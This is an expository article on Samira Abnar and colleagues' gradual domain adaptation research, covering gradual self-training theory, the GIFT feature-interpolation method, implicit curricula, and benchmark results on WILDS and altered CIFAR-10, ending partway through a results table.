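# Samira Abnar's research on gradual domain adaptation and distribution shift

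## Distribution shift and gradual self-training

Gradual domain adaptation is a set of machine learning methods for adapting a trained model to data unlike its training data. The model adapts in small steps, each close enough to the last for it to handle, whereas most other adaptation methods cross the whole gap at once. In *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* (2021), a preprint from Google Research, Samira Abnar, Rianne van den Berg, Golnaz Ghiasi and colleagues asked what an image classifier can do when nobody has collected or ordered the data for those steps.

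Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a classifier may be trained to detect tumours in images of stained tissue. Laboratories differ in their stains, procedures and scanners, so the same disease looks slightly different from one hospital to the next. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. One of them contains 455,954 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and its test images come from a hospital not in the training set. On all ten datasets, models trained with standard methods did substantially worse on the shifted data than on data like the training set. Abnar and her co-authors used the same tissue images, training on those from three hospitals and adapting to a fourth.

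Larger models are still sensitive to which hospital an image came from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten large networks pre-trained on tissue images. For each image, they counted how many of its 50 nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation shared its cancer type and how many shared its medical centre. Cancer type outweighed medical centre in only one model, Virchow2, by a ratio of 1.2. In the worst case, when a simple classifier got the cancer type wrong, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the image, compared with 20% expected by chance. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a wider evaluation of 20 such models by Kömen and colleagues. None was fully robust, and correcting both the stain colours and the representations did not remove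 the drop in performance between centres.

Abnar has also studied how large pre-trained models handle unfamiliar data. ML Anthology lists ten of Abnar's publications, most of them on language models, transformers and generative models, but two concern how well pre-training transfers to new tasks. For *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (ICLR 2022), Abnar, Dehghani, Neyshabur and Sedghi gathered more than 4,800 image models and compared their accuracy on the pre-training task with their accuracy on more than 20 other tasks. As pre-training accuracy rose, accuracy on the other tasks levelled off, often well below 100%. It levelled off early on images of colorectal tissue and aerial images of land use, which differ from the pre-training images. On these tasks, features from a lower layer of the network worked as well as the top layer's or better. They concluded that developers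 should invest in the diversity of data as well as in scale. Abnar later worked at Apple with Huang, Seto and colleagues on *Aggregate-and-Adapt Natural Language Prompts for Downstream Generalization of CLIP* (NeurIPS 2024). CLIP matches images with text, and it can struggle with satellite imagery or with telling car models apart. The team distilled written descriptions of the classes into the prompts that steer CLIP, and found the method particularly helpful on unusual views and on data outside the training distribution. Both papers rely mainly on a few labelled examples from the new task, whereas the 2021 preprint uses none.

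### Three aims under one name

The preprint is about unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a model first learns from labelled data in a source domain and then must adapt to unlabelled data in a target domain. Success means low error on the target. The two domains must share some underlying features, or the source labels would be no help. But researchers who work on distribution shift want different things from a model, and those differences matter for judging the preprint.

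Some researchers want a single model that stays accurate under shifts that weren't sampled in advance. Koh and colleagues call this domain generalization. The model is trained on data from several hospitals, then tested on a hospital absent from that data. It can rely only on the variety among the training hospitals, from which it might learn to ignore differences in slide staining.

Other methods aim for representations that are the same in both domains. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues described one, domain-adversarial training (DANN), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). It attaches two classifiers to a network's internal features, one to predict the label and one to predict whether an example comes from the source or the target. Training adjusts the features so that the label classifier does well and the domain classifier does badly, which pushes the features toward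 carrying no information about an example's domain. According to the theory behind the method, target error can be low only if a single classifier can do well on both domains.

Abnar and colleagues instead aim to move the model to the target, and they do not need that condition. They illustrate this with a toy dataset of two crescents, one per class, which they rotate by 90 degrees to make the target. Similar points in the two domains then have conflicting labels, so no classifier can do well on both. A small network trained on the source alone scores about 50% on the target. With real data from the rotations in between, self-training improves that figure by about 40%.

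Adaptation may make the model worse on the source domain, because Abnar and colleagues do not train on source data during adaptation. They grant that doing so could sometimes help on both domains, but they see no reason to assume that one model can fit both. A hospital group that used the method might therefore need a separate adapted model for each site. Success at one site would not show that the model could handle the next hospital without adapting again, so this is robustness in a narrower sense than domain generalization.

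### Why small steps can succeed

Self-training is the tool for moving the model. A teacher model, trained on the source, predicts labels for unlabelled examples. These predictions are pseudo-labels, and a student model trains on them as if they were true. In symbols, for a teacher $\theta$ and a set $S$ of unlabelled examples,

$$ST(\theta,S)=\arg\min_{\theta'}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\ell\big(M_{\theta'}(x),\,\mathrm{sign}(M_\theta(x))\big),$$

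where $M_\theta(x)$ is the model's score for example $x$, its sign is the predicted class, and $\ell$ is the training loss. The weakness is plain enough. If the teacher is mostly wrong about the new data, the student learns the mistakes.

In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) analysed a way around this. Gradual self-training uses unlabelled samples $S_1,\dots,S_T$ from a sequence of distributions that starts near the source, passes through intermediate distributions and ends at the target. It fits $\theta_0$ on the labelled source data, then sets $\theta_t=ST(\theta_{t-1},S_t)$ for each step in turn. Each student becomes the teacher for the next sample, which is slightly further from the source.

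Their main theorem concerns two classes and linear classifiers whose weight vector has length at most $R$. Such a classifier can aim to keep the data at a distance of $1/R$, the margin, from its decision boundary. The proof needs four assumptions:

- In every distribution along the way, some linear classifier separates the classes with a loss of at most $\alpha^*$. It need not be the same classifier each time.
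- Between neighbouring distributions, each class moves by at most $\rho$, with $\rho<1/R$. The measure is the Wasserstein-infinity distance: the farthest that any point has to travel when one distribution turns into the other in the most economical way.
- The proportions of the two classes stay constant.
- The data are not too large on average, so that $\mathbb{E}\|X\|^2\le B^2$.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. If a classifier gets every source example right with the full margin, and no point moves as far as the margin, then no point crosses the boundary and every pseudo-label in the next sample is correct. With enough data, the student can then find a new boundary with a full margin, and the process can repeat. This reasoning doesn't apply to a direct jump to a distant distribution. Kumar and colleagues construct three successive distributions in which a model with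 zero loss on the first gets every example in the third wrong. Self-training directly on the third doesn't correct the model, because every pseudo-label is wrong too.

Real classifiers start with some error, and the theorem limits how fast it can grow. It uses the ramp loss, which is 0 for a confidently correct prediction, 1 for a wrong one, and in between for a correct prediction near the boundary. A shift of $\rho$ changes the model's score by at most $\rho R$. So any point that the teacher now misclassifies must already have had a loss of at least $1-\rho R$ before the shift, and the share of wrong pseudo-labels is at most the old loss divided by $1-\rho R$. Those wrong labels can do damage twice, once by pulling the student away from the best classifier and again when the true labels replace the pseudo-labels in the final reckoning. Hence the factor of 2 in the bound for a single step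 from distribution $P$ to distribution $Q$:

$$L(\theta',Q)\le\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L(\theta,P)+\alpha^*+\frac{4BR+\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of unlabelled examples, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Chaining $T$ steps multiplies the factors. Write $\beta$ for the factor $2/(1-\rho R)$, and $\varepsilon_n$ for the last term above with $\delta/T$ in place of $\delta$, which is the error that comes from having only $n$ examples at each step. If the source model starts with loss $\alpha_0\ge\alpha^*$, then

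$$L(\theta_T,P_T)\le\beta^{T+1}(\alpha_0+\varepsilon_n).$$

The bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. Even for tiny shifts, $\beta$ is close to 2 and never below it, so a starting loss of 0.01 gives a bound of at least 0.64 after five steps. After six, the bound exceeds 1, the largest value the loss can take, and guarantees nothing. Under this analysis, splitting the path into smaller steps therefore doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues also give an example in which the loss itself grows exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data, so the growth isn't just due to a loose proof. Better results need stronger assumptions. If each class has a spherical Gaussian distribution, the first classifier is close to optimal and unlabelled data are unlimited, then an idealised form of gradual self-training recovers the optimal classifier at the target. Later work, including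 He and Wang's *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023), improved the general bound.

### Digits and portraits

Gradual self-training did better in the experiments than in the worst case. Rotated MNIST contains handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 5 degrees in the source, 5 to 60 in the intermediate data and 55 to 60 in the target. Each image appears at only one angle, so the model cannot track the same digit across angles. Portraits contains photographs of American high-school seniors, to be classified by gender. The first 2,000 images, from 1905 to 1935, are the source, the next 14,000 are the intermediate data, and 2,000 from 1969 to 1973 are the target. Kumar and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, went through the intermediate images in batches of 2,000, and at each step dropped the 10% of images on which the model was least confident. The table gives accuracy on the target, in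 per cent, with 90% confidence intervals over five runs.

| Method | Rotated MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, no adaptation | 31.9 ± 1.7 | 75.3 ± 1.6 |
| Self-training on the target only | 33.0 ± 2.2 | 76.9 ± 2.1 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data, pooled | 38.0 ± 1.6 | 78.9 ± 3.0 |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9 ± 1.2 | 83.8 ± 0.8 |

The amount of data does not explain the gap on the digits, because the target-only method used as many unlabelled images as the gradual one. The gain on Portraits is much smaller, but that dataset is more realistic, and it breaks one of the assumptions because the proportion of women changes over the years. The basic pattern also appears with a quite different method. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), adapting directly from upright digits to digits rotated by 60 degrees worked less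 well than going through one intermediate angle.

Gradual self-training also depends on regularization, techniques that keep a network from fitting its training labels too closely. A student can reproduce its teacher's pseudo-labels perfectly by not changing, so it needs regularization to push it toward a new margin. In a separate comparison, turning regularization off cut accuracy on the digits from 83.8% to 45.8%. Replacing hard pseudo-labels with the teacher's probabilities cut it to 44.1%.

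Two further tests show the method's limits. In the first, Kumar and colleagues built the intermediate stages by swapping more and more target images into the source set, so the mixture changed gradually but no digit appeared at an intermediate angle. Gradual self-training scored 33.5%, against 33.0% for adapting directly to the target. To help, an intermediate distribution has to contain examples that themselves fall between source and target. In the second test, they extended the Portraits sequence to 20,000 intermediate images and a later target. Gradual self-training still scored highest, but only 60.6%.

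### The two conditions

From this work Abnar and colleagues draw two conditions for adapting a model by gradual self-training:

- **(a)** Samples from intermediate distributions between source and target are available.
- **(b)** Each sample is marked with its amount of shift from the source.

Rotated MNIST meets both conditions by construction, and Portraits meets them because its photographs are ordered by date. Few applications meet them so easily. A new hospital's slides already have the new stain, and there may be no laboratory whose stain lies halfway between the old and the new. In other cases, intermediate data once existed but nobody kept them. *Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), on labelling images pixel by pixel, describes the need for unlabelled intermediate data as often impractical, and *Transfer learning via interpolating structures*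 (2026) still describes observed intermediate domains as the field's standard assumption. Condition (b) is even harder to meet. A date or an angle can stand in for the amount of shift, but a mixed set of images from different scanners has no obvious order, so someone would have to measure how far each image lies from the source.

Abnar and colleagues think that (a) may hold in many real cases, because a varied target domain can contain some examples that are still close to the source. They hypothesize that (a) is then enough, since the examples can be ordered by the model's own confidence. The pooled result in the table is a reason for caution, because that method had all the intermediate digits, lacked only their order, and reached 38.0%. But it dropped just a tenth of the images in each round, so most of the strongly rotated digits entered training from the start, when the model mislabeled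 about two in three of them. To replace condition (b), confidence-based selection would have to keep such images out of training until the model could label them reliably. Where (a) fails as well, there are no intermediate examples to order, so the preprint proposes GIFT (Gradual Interpolation of Features toward Target), which creates artificial ones by mixing internal representations of source and target data.

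## How iterative self-training and GIFT work

Iterative self-training starts with a source model as the teacher and uses only unlabelled target data. In each round, the teacher labels the target examples, and a student trains on the share labelled with the highest confidence. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round, and a better teacher can correct an earlier one's mistakes. Abnar and colleagues measure confidence by the gap between the highest and lowest logits, the raw scores a network gives each class. Gradual methods usually label each dataset in a single pass and then drop a fixed share, such as the least confident 10%, according to *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025). That paper proposes labelling in batches instead, so that later batches benefit from what the classifier learned on earlier ones.

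### The implicit curriculum

Curriculum learning means training a model on easy examples before hard ones. Normally someone has to supply the order. Abnar and colleagues argue that iterative self-training can find an order by itself, which they call an implicit curriculum. The argument rests on three premises:

- The target data include some examples that differ only mildly from the source.
- The model is more confident on these than on strongly shifted examples, so it trains on them first.
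- That training makes the model right about somewhat harder examples, and the process repeats until it covers the whole target.

A target domain may have no mildly shifted examples. If a hospital uses one stain and one scanner, its slides may all differ from the source by about the same amount. The confidence filter will still select some slides, but they will be no closer to the source than the rest, so iterative self-training amounts to repeated direct adaptation. GIFT is meant for such cases, but they are hard to identify in advance because the target data come without labels or any measure of shift.

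In *Gradual Domain Adaptation without Indexed Intermediate Domains*, Chen and Chao (2022) dispute that confidence tracks the amount of shift. They argue that a model is most confident about examples that are easy to classify, which need not be the ones nearest the source. For instance, a neatly written 1 rotated by 30 degrees might be easier to recognise than a sloppy 4 rotated by 5 degrees. They tested this on the rotated digits and the yearbook portraits, without giving the model the order of the intermediate images. At each step, they trained the latest model on the remaining images it was most confident about. On the digits, accuracy on the target was 45.5%, compared with 39.5% for a random order and 87.9% for the true order of angles. On the portraits, it was 79.3%, below the 81.1% for a random order.

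Chen and Chao attribute this to confidence not reflecting where the target lies. When they instead ordered the images with a second classifier, trained to tell source from target, accuracy rose to 85.7% on the digits and 83.4% on the portraits. The unlabelled images therefore contained enough information to order them, most of which was not captured by confidence. Importantly, the test differs from iterative self-training in that each intermediate image left the pool after one use, so the model could not relabel it. Iterative self-training selects again from all the target data after every teacher update, so it may recover from a poor early choice.

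There are also more general reasons to distrust confidence under distribution shift. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, are almost always highly confident on inputs far enough from their training data. These networks are piecewise linear, so far enough out in almost any direction, one logit grows faster than the others, which widens the gap that Abnar and colleagues use to measure confidence. A new hospital's slides are probably not that far from the training data, but confidence can mislead at much smaller distances too.

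In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on features from 16 image networks, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise and blur to satellite images. As the corruption grew, the benefit of dropping the least confident 10% of predictions shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident networks it turned negative. Confidence also correlated only weakly with how far an input had drifted, at about −0.17 for networks pre-trained on everyday photographs and −0.07 for those pre-trained on satellite images. However, they tested each severity of corruption separately. Confidence might be more useful on a target that mixes mild and severe cases, as the implicit curriculum requires.

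Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including tissue images with different stains. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pre-trained models were consistently better calibrated, with and without shift, than those trained from scratch. But an implicit curriculum depends on the order of the confidence scores, and good calibration does not guarantee a good order. For example, temperature scaling, a standard way to improve calibration, divides all the logits by the same constant. Every gap between logits shrinks by the same factor, so the model would select the same examples as before.

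### How errors build up

Training on easy examples prepares the model for harder ones only if the easy examples have the right labels. Wrong labels lead to confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes how a model that trains on its own wrong predictions becomes more confident in them and tends to resist later changes. Iterative self-training is especially vulnerable because a wrong label that gains confidence in one round is more likely to pass the filter in the next.

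Distribution shift makes the problem worse. *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* (2021) found that pseudo-labels under shift favour a few classes, while other classes hardly appear. Reliable pseudo-labels are also much harder to pick out than without shift. The model gets no training on a class that is missing from the selected examples, so later rounds may have trouble recovering it.

The theory gives a rough idea of how much harm repeated self-training can do. Kumar and colleagues showed that even when the data do not shift, one round can double the loss, from $\alpha$ to $2\alpha$. Over $T$ rounds, a starting loss of $\alpha_0$ can grow to at most $(T+1)\alpha_0$. This is much slower than the exponential growth possible under gradual shift, but an extra round on the same target data still helps only if it corrects more mistakes than it adds.

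Those bounds do not include a confidence filter. Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues analyse the common practice of keeping a fixed percentage of the most confident examples in *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. A lower percentage means fewer wrong labels but leaves out more of the data. Under their conditions, both problems accumulate only logarithmically. Some of those conditions link confidence to correctness, but Lehmann and colleagues found that this link weakens under severe shift.

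### The GIFT algorithm

GIFT replaces the missing intermediate examples with virtual samples. Each one mixes the representation $z_i^s$ of a source example with the representation $z_j^t$ of a target example:

$$\hat z_{ij}=(1-\lambda)z_i^s+\lambda z_j^t,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how far the sample lies along the way to the target. Abnar and colleagues use it as follows:

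1. Make the student an exact copy of the teacher, which has already trained on the source. Set $\lambda=0$.
2. Draw a batch of labelled source examples and an equally large batch of unlabelled target examples. The teacher predicts a label for each target example.
3. Pair each source example with a target example.
4. Mix the two representations in each pair. The source representation comes from the student's lower layers, and the target representation comes from the teacher's.
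5. Run each mixture through the rest of the teacher's layers to get a pseudo-label.
6. Rank the mixtures by the gap between their highest and lowest logits, and keep a fixed share with the largest gaps.
7. Train the student on the mixtures that remain.
8. After repeating steps 2 to 7 a set number of times, raise $\lambda$ by a small amount $\delta$ and replace the teacher with the student. Return to step 2 unless $\lambda$ now exceeds 1.

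When $\lambda=0$, the virtual samples are source examples. When $\lambda=1$, they are target examples, so the last round is ordinary self-training on the target, but with a teacher that has already adapted most of the way to it. The schedule for $\lambda$ sets the easy-to-hard order, and the confidence filter only removes low-confidence mixtures within each round. The schedule seems to matter, because extra teacher updates helped much less when Abnar and colleagues presented every value of $\lambda$ at once.

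They mix at the first three layers of the network: the input, the first convolutional layer and the layer above it. The remaining layers can process the mixture directly, so no corresponding real image is needed. The training signal also passes back through the mixture into the layers below. As the algorithm is written, though, the student's lower layers receive this signal only through the source part, which has weight $1-\lambda$, so the signal they receive fades as $\lambda$ approaches 1. This doesn't apply when the mixing takes place at the input, which has no layers below it.

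Two penalties constrain the student during adaptation. Weight decay, with a coefficient of 0.01, favours small weights. The second penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, grows with the distance between the model's weights and their initial values, which limits the damage a run of bad pseudo-labels can do. Kumar and colleagues' analysis of classes with Gaussian distributions also requires each new classifier to stay within a fixed distance of the previous one, because the search could otherwise settle on a bad solution further away. But that limit moves with the model, whereas the second penalty keeps growing as the model moves away from its initial weights, so it could hold the model back when the shift is large.

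### A worked example

This example illustrates GIFT in one dimension. Suppose the negative class in the source is at −1 and the positive class is at +1. The source model puts its boundary halfway between them, at 0. In the target, both classes have moved 1.5 to the right, so the negative class is at 0.5 and the positive class is at 2.5.

Direct self-training fails here, because both target classes lie to the right of 0 and the teacher labels them both positive. GIFT can instead pair −1 with 0.5 and +1 with 2.5. At $\lambda=0.5$, the mixtures are

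$$0.5(-1)+0.5(0.5)=-0.25\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5(1)+0.5(2.5)=1.75.$$

The teacher correctly labels the first negative and the second positive. If the student also puts its boundary halfway between the classes, the boundary moves to 0.75. The student then becomes the teacher and labels both target classes correctly, 0.5 as negative and 2.5 as positive. One more round at $\lambda=1$ moves the boundary to 1.5, halfway between the target classes.

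This works for the same reason as gradual self-training on real intermediate data. The boundary always has a margin of 1 on each side, and raising $\lambda$ by $\delta$ moves the mixtures by $1.5\delta$. As long as $\delta$ is below 2/3, no mixture crosses the boundary before the student updates it. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in one step would move the mixtures by 1.5, which is more than the margin.

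The example also shows why Abnar and colleagues leave the source labels out of training during adaptation. The final boundary at 1.5 puts the positive source class, at +1, on the wrong side. With a shift of 1.5, any boundary between 0.5 and 1 would classify both domains correctly, though with a narrow margin. If the target classes were at 1.5 and 3.5, no boundary would be right for both, and continued training on the source labels would pull the model away from the target. GIFT could still reach that target with steps of $\lambda$ below 0.4. GIFT uses the true source labels only to choose pairs. Even at $\lambda=0$, when the virtual samples are pure source examples, the student learns from the teacher's predictions.

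### How GIFT differs from mixup

GIFT resembles mixup, a common training technique that blends two labelled examples into a new one. Manifold mixup does the same with internal representations, at a randomly chosen layer. Both techniques blend the labels in the same proportions as the examples:

$$\hat z_{ij}=(1-\lambda)z_i+\lambda z_j,\qquad \hat y_{ij}=(1-\lambda)y_i+\lambda y_j.$$

A mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label that is 70% cat and 30% dog. The value of $\lambda$ is random, and mixup acts as a regularizer. The 2019 paper on confirmation bias recommends mixup for this purpose because it makes networks better calibrated, but finds that it is not always enough when labelled examples are scarce.

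In GIFT, $\lambda$ follows a schedule, each pair has one source and one target example, and the label is the teacher's prediction for the mixture. The last difference is crucial because the target has no true labels to blend. In the worked example, blending would combine the negative label of the source example at −1 with the teacher's wrong positive label for the target example at 0.5, so the mixture at −0.25 would be labeled half positive. When the teacher labels the mixture directly, it gets the label right, even though it still misclassifies the target example.

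Abnar and colleagues also use mixup itself, at the earlier stage when the model trains on labelled source data. One of their variants shifts and rescales the features of one image until they match the mean and spread of another's:

$$T_{i\to j}(z)=\mu_j+\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_i}(z-\mu_i).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature across the image. The variant then mixes the original features with the transformed ones but keeps the first image's label, on the assumption that the image's content hasn't changed. This assumption comes from methods that redraw a photograph in another style.

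*Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) describes two other adaptation methods that also use mixtures of source and target data. FixBi trains one model that leans toward the source and another that leans toward the target, and each learns from the other's outputs. DM-ADA uses intermediate data to make representations the same across domains. GIFT instead moves a single model along the path from source to target.

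### Choosing the pairs

The simplest rule is to pair source and target examples at random. With ten equally common classes, only about one pair in ten would share a class. Abnar and colleagues found that random pairing worked worse than rules that use labels.

A second rule is to pair at random within the same label. For each source example, the algorithm shuffles the target batch and takes the first example whose pseudo-label matches the source label. This takes little compute, but it depends on the teacher's labels for the target, which adaptation is supposed to improve. In the worked example, the teacher labels both target classes positive, so the negative source example has no match, and the algorithm as written takes the first target example in the shuffled batch. The positive source example matches both target classes, so its partner is random too.

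The third rule is to choose the pairing with the lowest total cost, where the cost of a pair depends on the distance between the two representations and on whether their labels agree. Abnar and colleagues use the Sinkhorn algorithm, which approximates this pairing by repeatedly rescaling a table of weights until every example has its proper share. In the worked example, the correct pairs have a total squared distance of $1.5^2+1.5^2=4.5$. The wrong pairs, −1 with 2.5 and +1 with 0.5, total $3.5^2+0.5^2=12.5$. A penalty for disagreeing labels would not change the choice, because each pairing has exactly one pair whose labels disagree. Least-cost pairing is a small case of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. He, Wang and colleagues later built a method on optimal transport.

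In the experiments, pairing by distance and pairing by pseudo-label gave similar results, and Abnar and colleagues conclude that pairing by pseudo-label, which takes less computation, is good enough in practice. The example suggests that this is true only while the teacher still finds every class in the target. *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* found that under shift some classes nearly vanish from the pseudo-labels, and pairing by distance would then work better.

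If GIFT pairs examples from different classes, the student can learn the wrong labels for the target data. Suppose GIFT pairs the negative source example at −1 with the positive target example at 2.5. At $\lambda=0.25$ the mixture is at −0.125, and the teacher labels it negative, although it is moving toward a positive example. If the other pair is also wrong, both mixtures reach 0.75 at $\lambda=0.5$, and the student must give them the same label. In a high-dimensional representation, the two paths may never meet. The teacher may then be right at every small step, in that each mixture keeps the label of its source example, but the student will still end up with the classes swapped. The confidence filter might not catch this, since the mixtures could stay far from the boundary throughout.

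Pairing that minimizes total squared distance can also make this mistake. If two classes start at opposite points on a circle of radius 1 and are rotated by 120 degrees to make the target, each target class is nearer to the other class's old position than to its own. The correct pairs have a total squared distance of 6 and the wrong pairs only 2, so the algorithm selects the wrong ones. Distances between early representations, which are close to the raw image, may also reflect colour and layout more than class.

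Differences in class proportions cause mismatched pairs even when the distances are reliable. If 50 of 100 source examples in a batch are negative but only 20 of 100 target examples are, any one-to-one pairing must match at least 30 negative source examples with positive target examples. Chen and Chao similarly warn that, in domain adaptation generally, matching two domains without regard to class can lead to poor results.

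## Results on artificial and natural shifts

On the two crescents, the source model scores about 50% after a 90-degree rotation. Real data from the intermediate rotations add about 40 percentage points. Abnar and colleagues found that GIFT, which uses data from only the two ends of the rotation, adds about 20. On this two-dimensional, two-class problem, artificial intermediate examples gave roughly half the benefit of real ones.

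This is a hard case for GIFT because mixing moves a point along a straight line, while rotation moves it along an arc. Suppose that GIFT mixes the raw coordinates and pairs every point with its own rotated copy. The halfway mixtures then form two crescents that are correctly turned by 45 degrees but shrunk to $1/\sqrt2$ of their size, so the margin between the classes is 29% narrower.

Finding the right pairs is also difficult. If the two classes sit at opposite points on a circle of radius 1, a 90-degree rotation leaves each target class equally far from both source classes. The correct and wrong pairs both have a total squared distance of 4, so only the shape of the crescents distinguishes them. Pseudo-labels don't help either, because a teacher with 50% accuracy on two classes does no better than chance. The size of GIFT's gain is perhaps surprising.

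### Altered photographs

The main controlled experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. Abnar and colleagues took ordinary photographs as the source and altered photographs as the target. Because they made the shifts themselves, they could decide whether a target contained any mildly shifted examples. Three of their five targets make the clearest comparison:

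- **Translation of 0–100%.** The images are displaced by varying amounts, starting from almost nothing, so the target has examples close to the source.
- **Translation of 50–100%.** The alteration is the same, but the milder half of the range is missing.
- **A single level of blur.** Every image has the same amount of blur, so no example is closer to the source than another in that respect.

If the implicit curriculum works as proposed, iterative self-training should cope with the first target and have trouble with the other two. The second still has some order, since a 50% displacement is milder than a 100% one, but the model must cross the first gap before it can use that order. The third has no such order. Abnar and colleagues report that iterative self-training does fall short when intermediate examples are missing, and that GIFT does better in those cases. On blur, after 1,000 training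 steps, iterative self-training performed worse than the model with no adaptation.

The comparison of the two translation tests is the best evidence for GIFT in the preprint, because only the content of the target changes between them. The comparison between the methods is less controlled, because they had different numbers of teacher updates (5 against 20 in the 1,000-step runs, and 2 against 20 in the 500-step runs). The number of updates itself affects the results, so some of the difference between iterative self-training and GIFT may come from how often the student replaced the teacher. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of updates, or tune the number separately for each.

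Another problem is that GIFT scored higher after 500 steps than after 1,000 on two of the five targets. Either the longer training made the model worse, or the difference is noise. If it made the model worse, users would need to know when to stop, and they have no direct way to find out without target labels. Readers can't tell which explanation is right because the tables give one figure per method and target, with no spread over repeated runs. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, gave confidence intervals. The preprint's captions and appendix also differ on the network and the batch size, which makes the experiments harder to repeat.

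### What the tracking establishes

Abnar and colleagues looked for the implicit curriculum directly by tracking the model's accuracy and confidence separately for different amounts of shift, which is possible only on data whose amount of shift is known. They conclude that iterative self-training naturally forms a curriculum when intermediate examples are present.

The tracking is good evidence that, for these alterations, the model's confidence is related to the amount of shift. Of the argument's premises, this is the one that Chen and Chao dispute. The tracking is weaker evidence that the order of training causes the improvement. A source model is likely to start out better on mildly shifted images, so the model would probably do better on them at every stage even if the order made no difference.

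One way to test the causal claim would be to fix the number of images and teacher updates and vary only which images the model trains on first. If choosing images at random worked as well as choosing those the model is most confident about, the curriculum would be a by-product of adaptation rather than its cause. Chen and Chao's comparison with a random order came close to this test, with mixed results.

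When Abnar and colleagues gave GIFT every value of $\lambda$ at once, teacher updates had a weaker effect. This is closer to causal evidence that the schedule matters, since both versions have the same kinds of mixtures available and differ only in schedule. However, the algorithm imposes this order, so the result doesn't show that a model can find an equally good one from its own confidence.

### Four natural shifts

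Abnar and colleagues then turned to four datasets in which nobody designed the shift:

- **Office-31** has photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three sources: Amazon product pages, a webcam and a digital SLR camera.
- **FMoW** has satellite images, to be classified by land use. The shift comes from differences in time and region.
- **Camelyon17** is the set of lymph-node images from five hospitals.
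- **ImageNet-R** has paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of objects that models usually learn from photographs.

Abnar and colleagues started from models already trained on the source, some of them with mixup or related techniques, then applied iterative self-training or GIFT. Iterative self-training improved on the models it started from. GIFT scored highest on two of the datasets, tied on one and trailed on one. The researchers see no big advantage for GIFT over iterative self-training on natural shifts.

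Abnar and her coauthors had expected real targets to contain some examples close to the source. The result fits that view, since GIFT would then have little to add. But the result could be the same if the targets had no such examples and GIFT's mixtures were poor substitutes for them. Telling these explanations apart would require a measure of how far each target image is from the source, like the one available for the altered photographs.

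Abnar and colleagues also did not state how they chose the "best" fine-tuned model, which they used as the starting point for adaptation. If they compared the candidates on labelled target images, they used information that a real user would lack. This would make both GIFT and iterative self-training look more useful than they are, though it would not necessarily favour GIFT.

The Office-31 result covers a single transfer. *VT-DUDA* (2026), a paper on generating target-style images, describes the standard protocol as averaging results over all six directed transfers among the three sources. A result on one transfer is weak evidence about the other five, because the shift from webcam photos to photos from a better camera is very different from the shift from product-page images to webcam photos.

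### WILDS 2.0

Later the same year, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested the use of unlabelled data on a much larger scale in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets to create WILDS 2.0, keeping the labelled data and evaluation metrics unchanged. They ran more than 600 experiments to compare methods that use the unlabelled data with standard training on source labels alone.

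Their procedure avoids two of the preprint's weaknesses. They repeated each result with 3 to 10 random seeds and reported the spread. They also chose settings on labelled data from separate validation domains. On Camelyon17, for example, they trained the model on three hospitals, chose the settings on a fourth and used a fifth as the target. Many users would not have labelled data from an extra domain, but choosing settings this way uses no labels from the target hospital.

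CORAL has the same aim as DANN, but it matches the means and covariances of the features in the two domains. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch are forms of self-training that make new pseudo-labels in every batch. Noisy Student is closer to iterative self-training. A teacher trains until it stops improving and then labels the images, and a student trains on distorted versions of them until it also stops improving. SwAV first learns general features by grouping unlabelled images and then trains on the source labels, without using pseudo-labels for the task.

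The table shows performance on the shifted test data, with the standard deviation across seeds. The score is average accuracy for Camelyon17 and accuracy in the worst region for FMoW, both in per cent. iWildCam tests recognition of animals in photographs from new camera traps, and its score is macro F1, which gives rare and common species equal weight.

| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
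| Source labels, no augmentation | 70.8 ± 7.2 | 33.7 ± 1.5 | 30.6 ± 1.1 |
| Source labels, with augmentation | 82.0 ± 7.4 | 34.8 ± 1.5 | 32.2 ± 1.2 |
| CORAL | 77.9 ± 6.6 | 34.1 ± 0.6 | 27.9 ± 0.4 |
| DANN | 68.4 ± 9.2 | 34.6 ± 1.7 | 31.9 ± 1.4 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 ± 8.2 | 33.7 ± 0.2 | 30.3 ± 0.4 |
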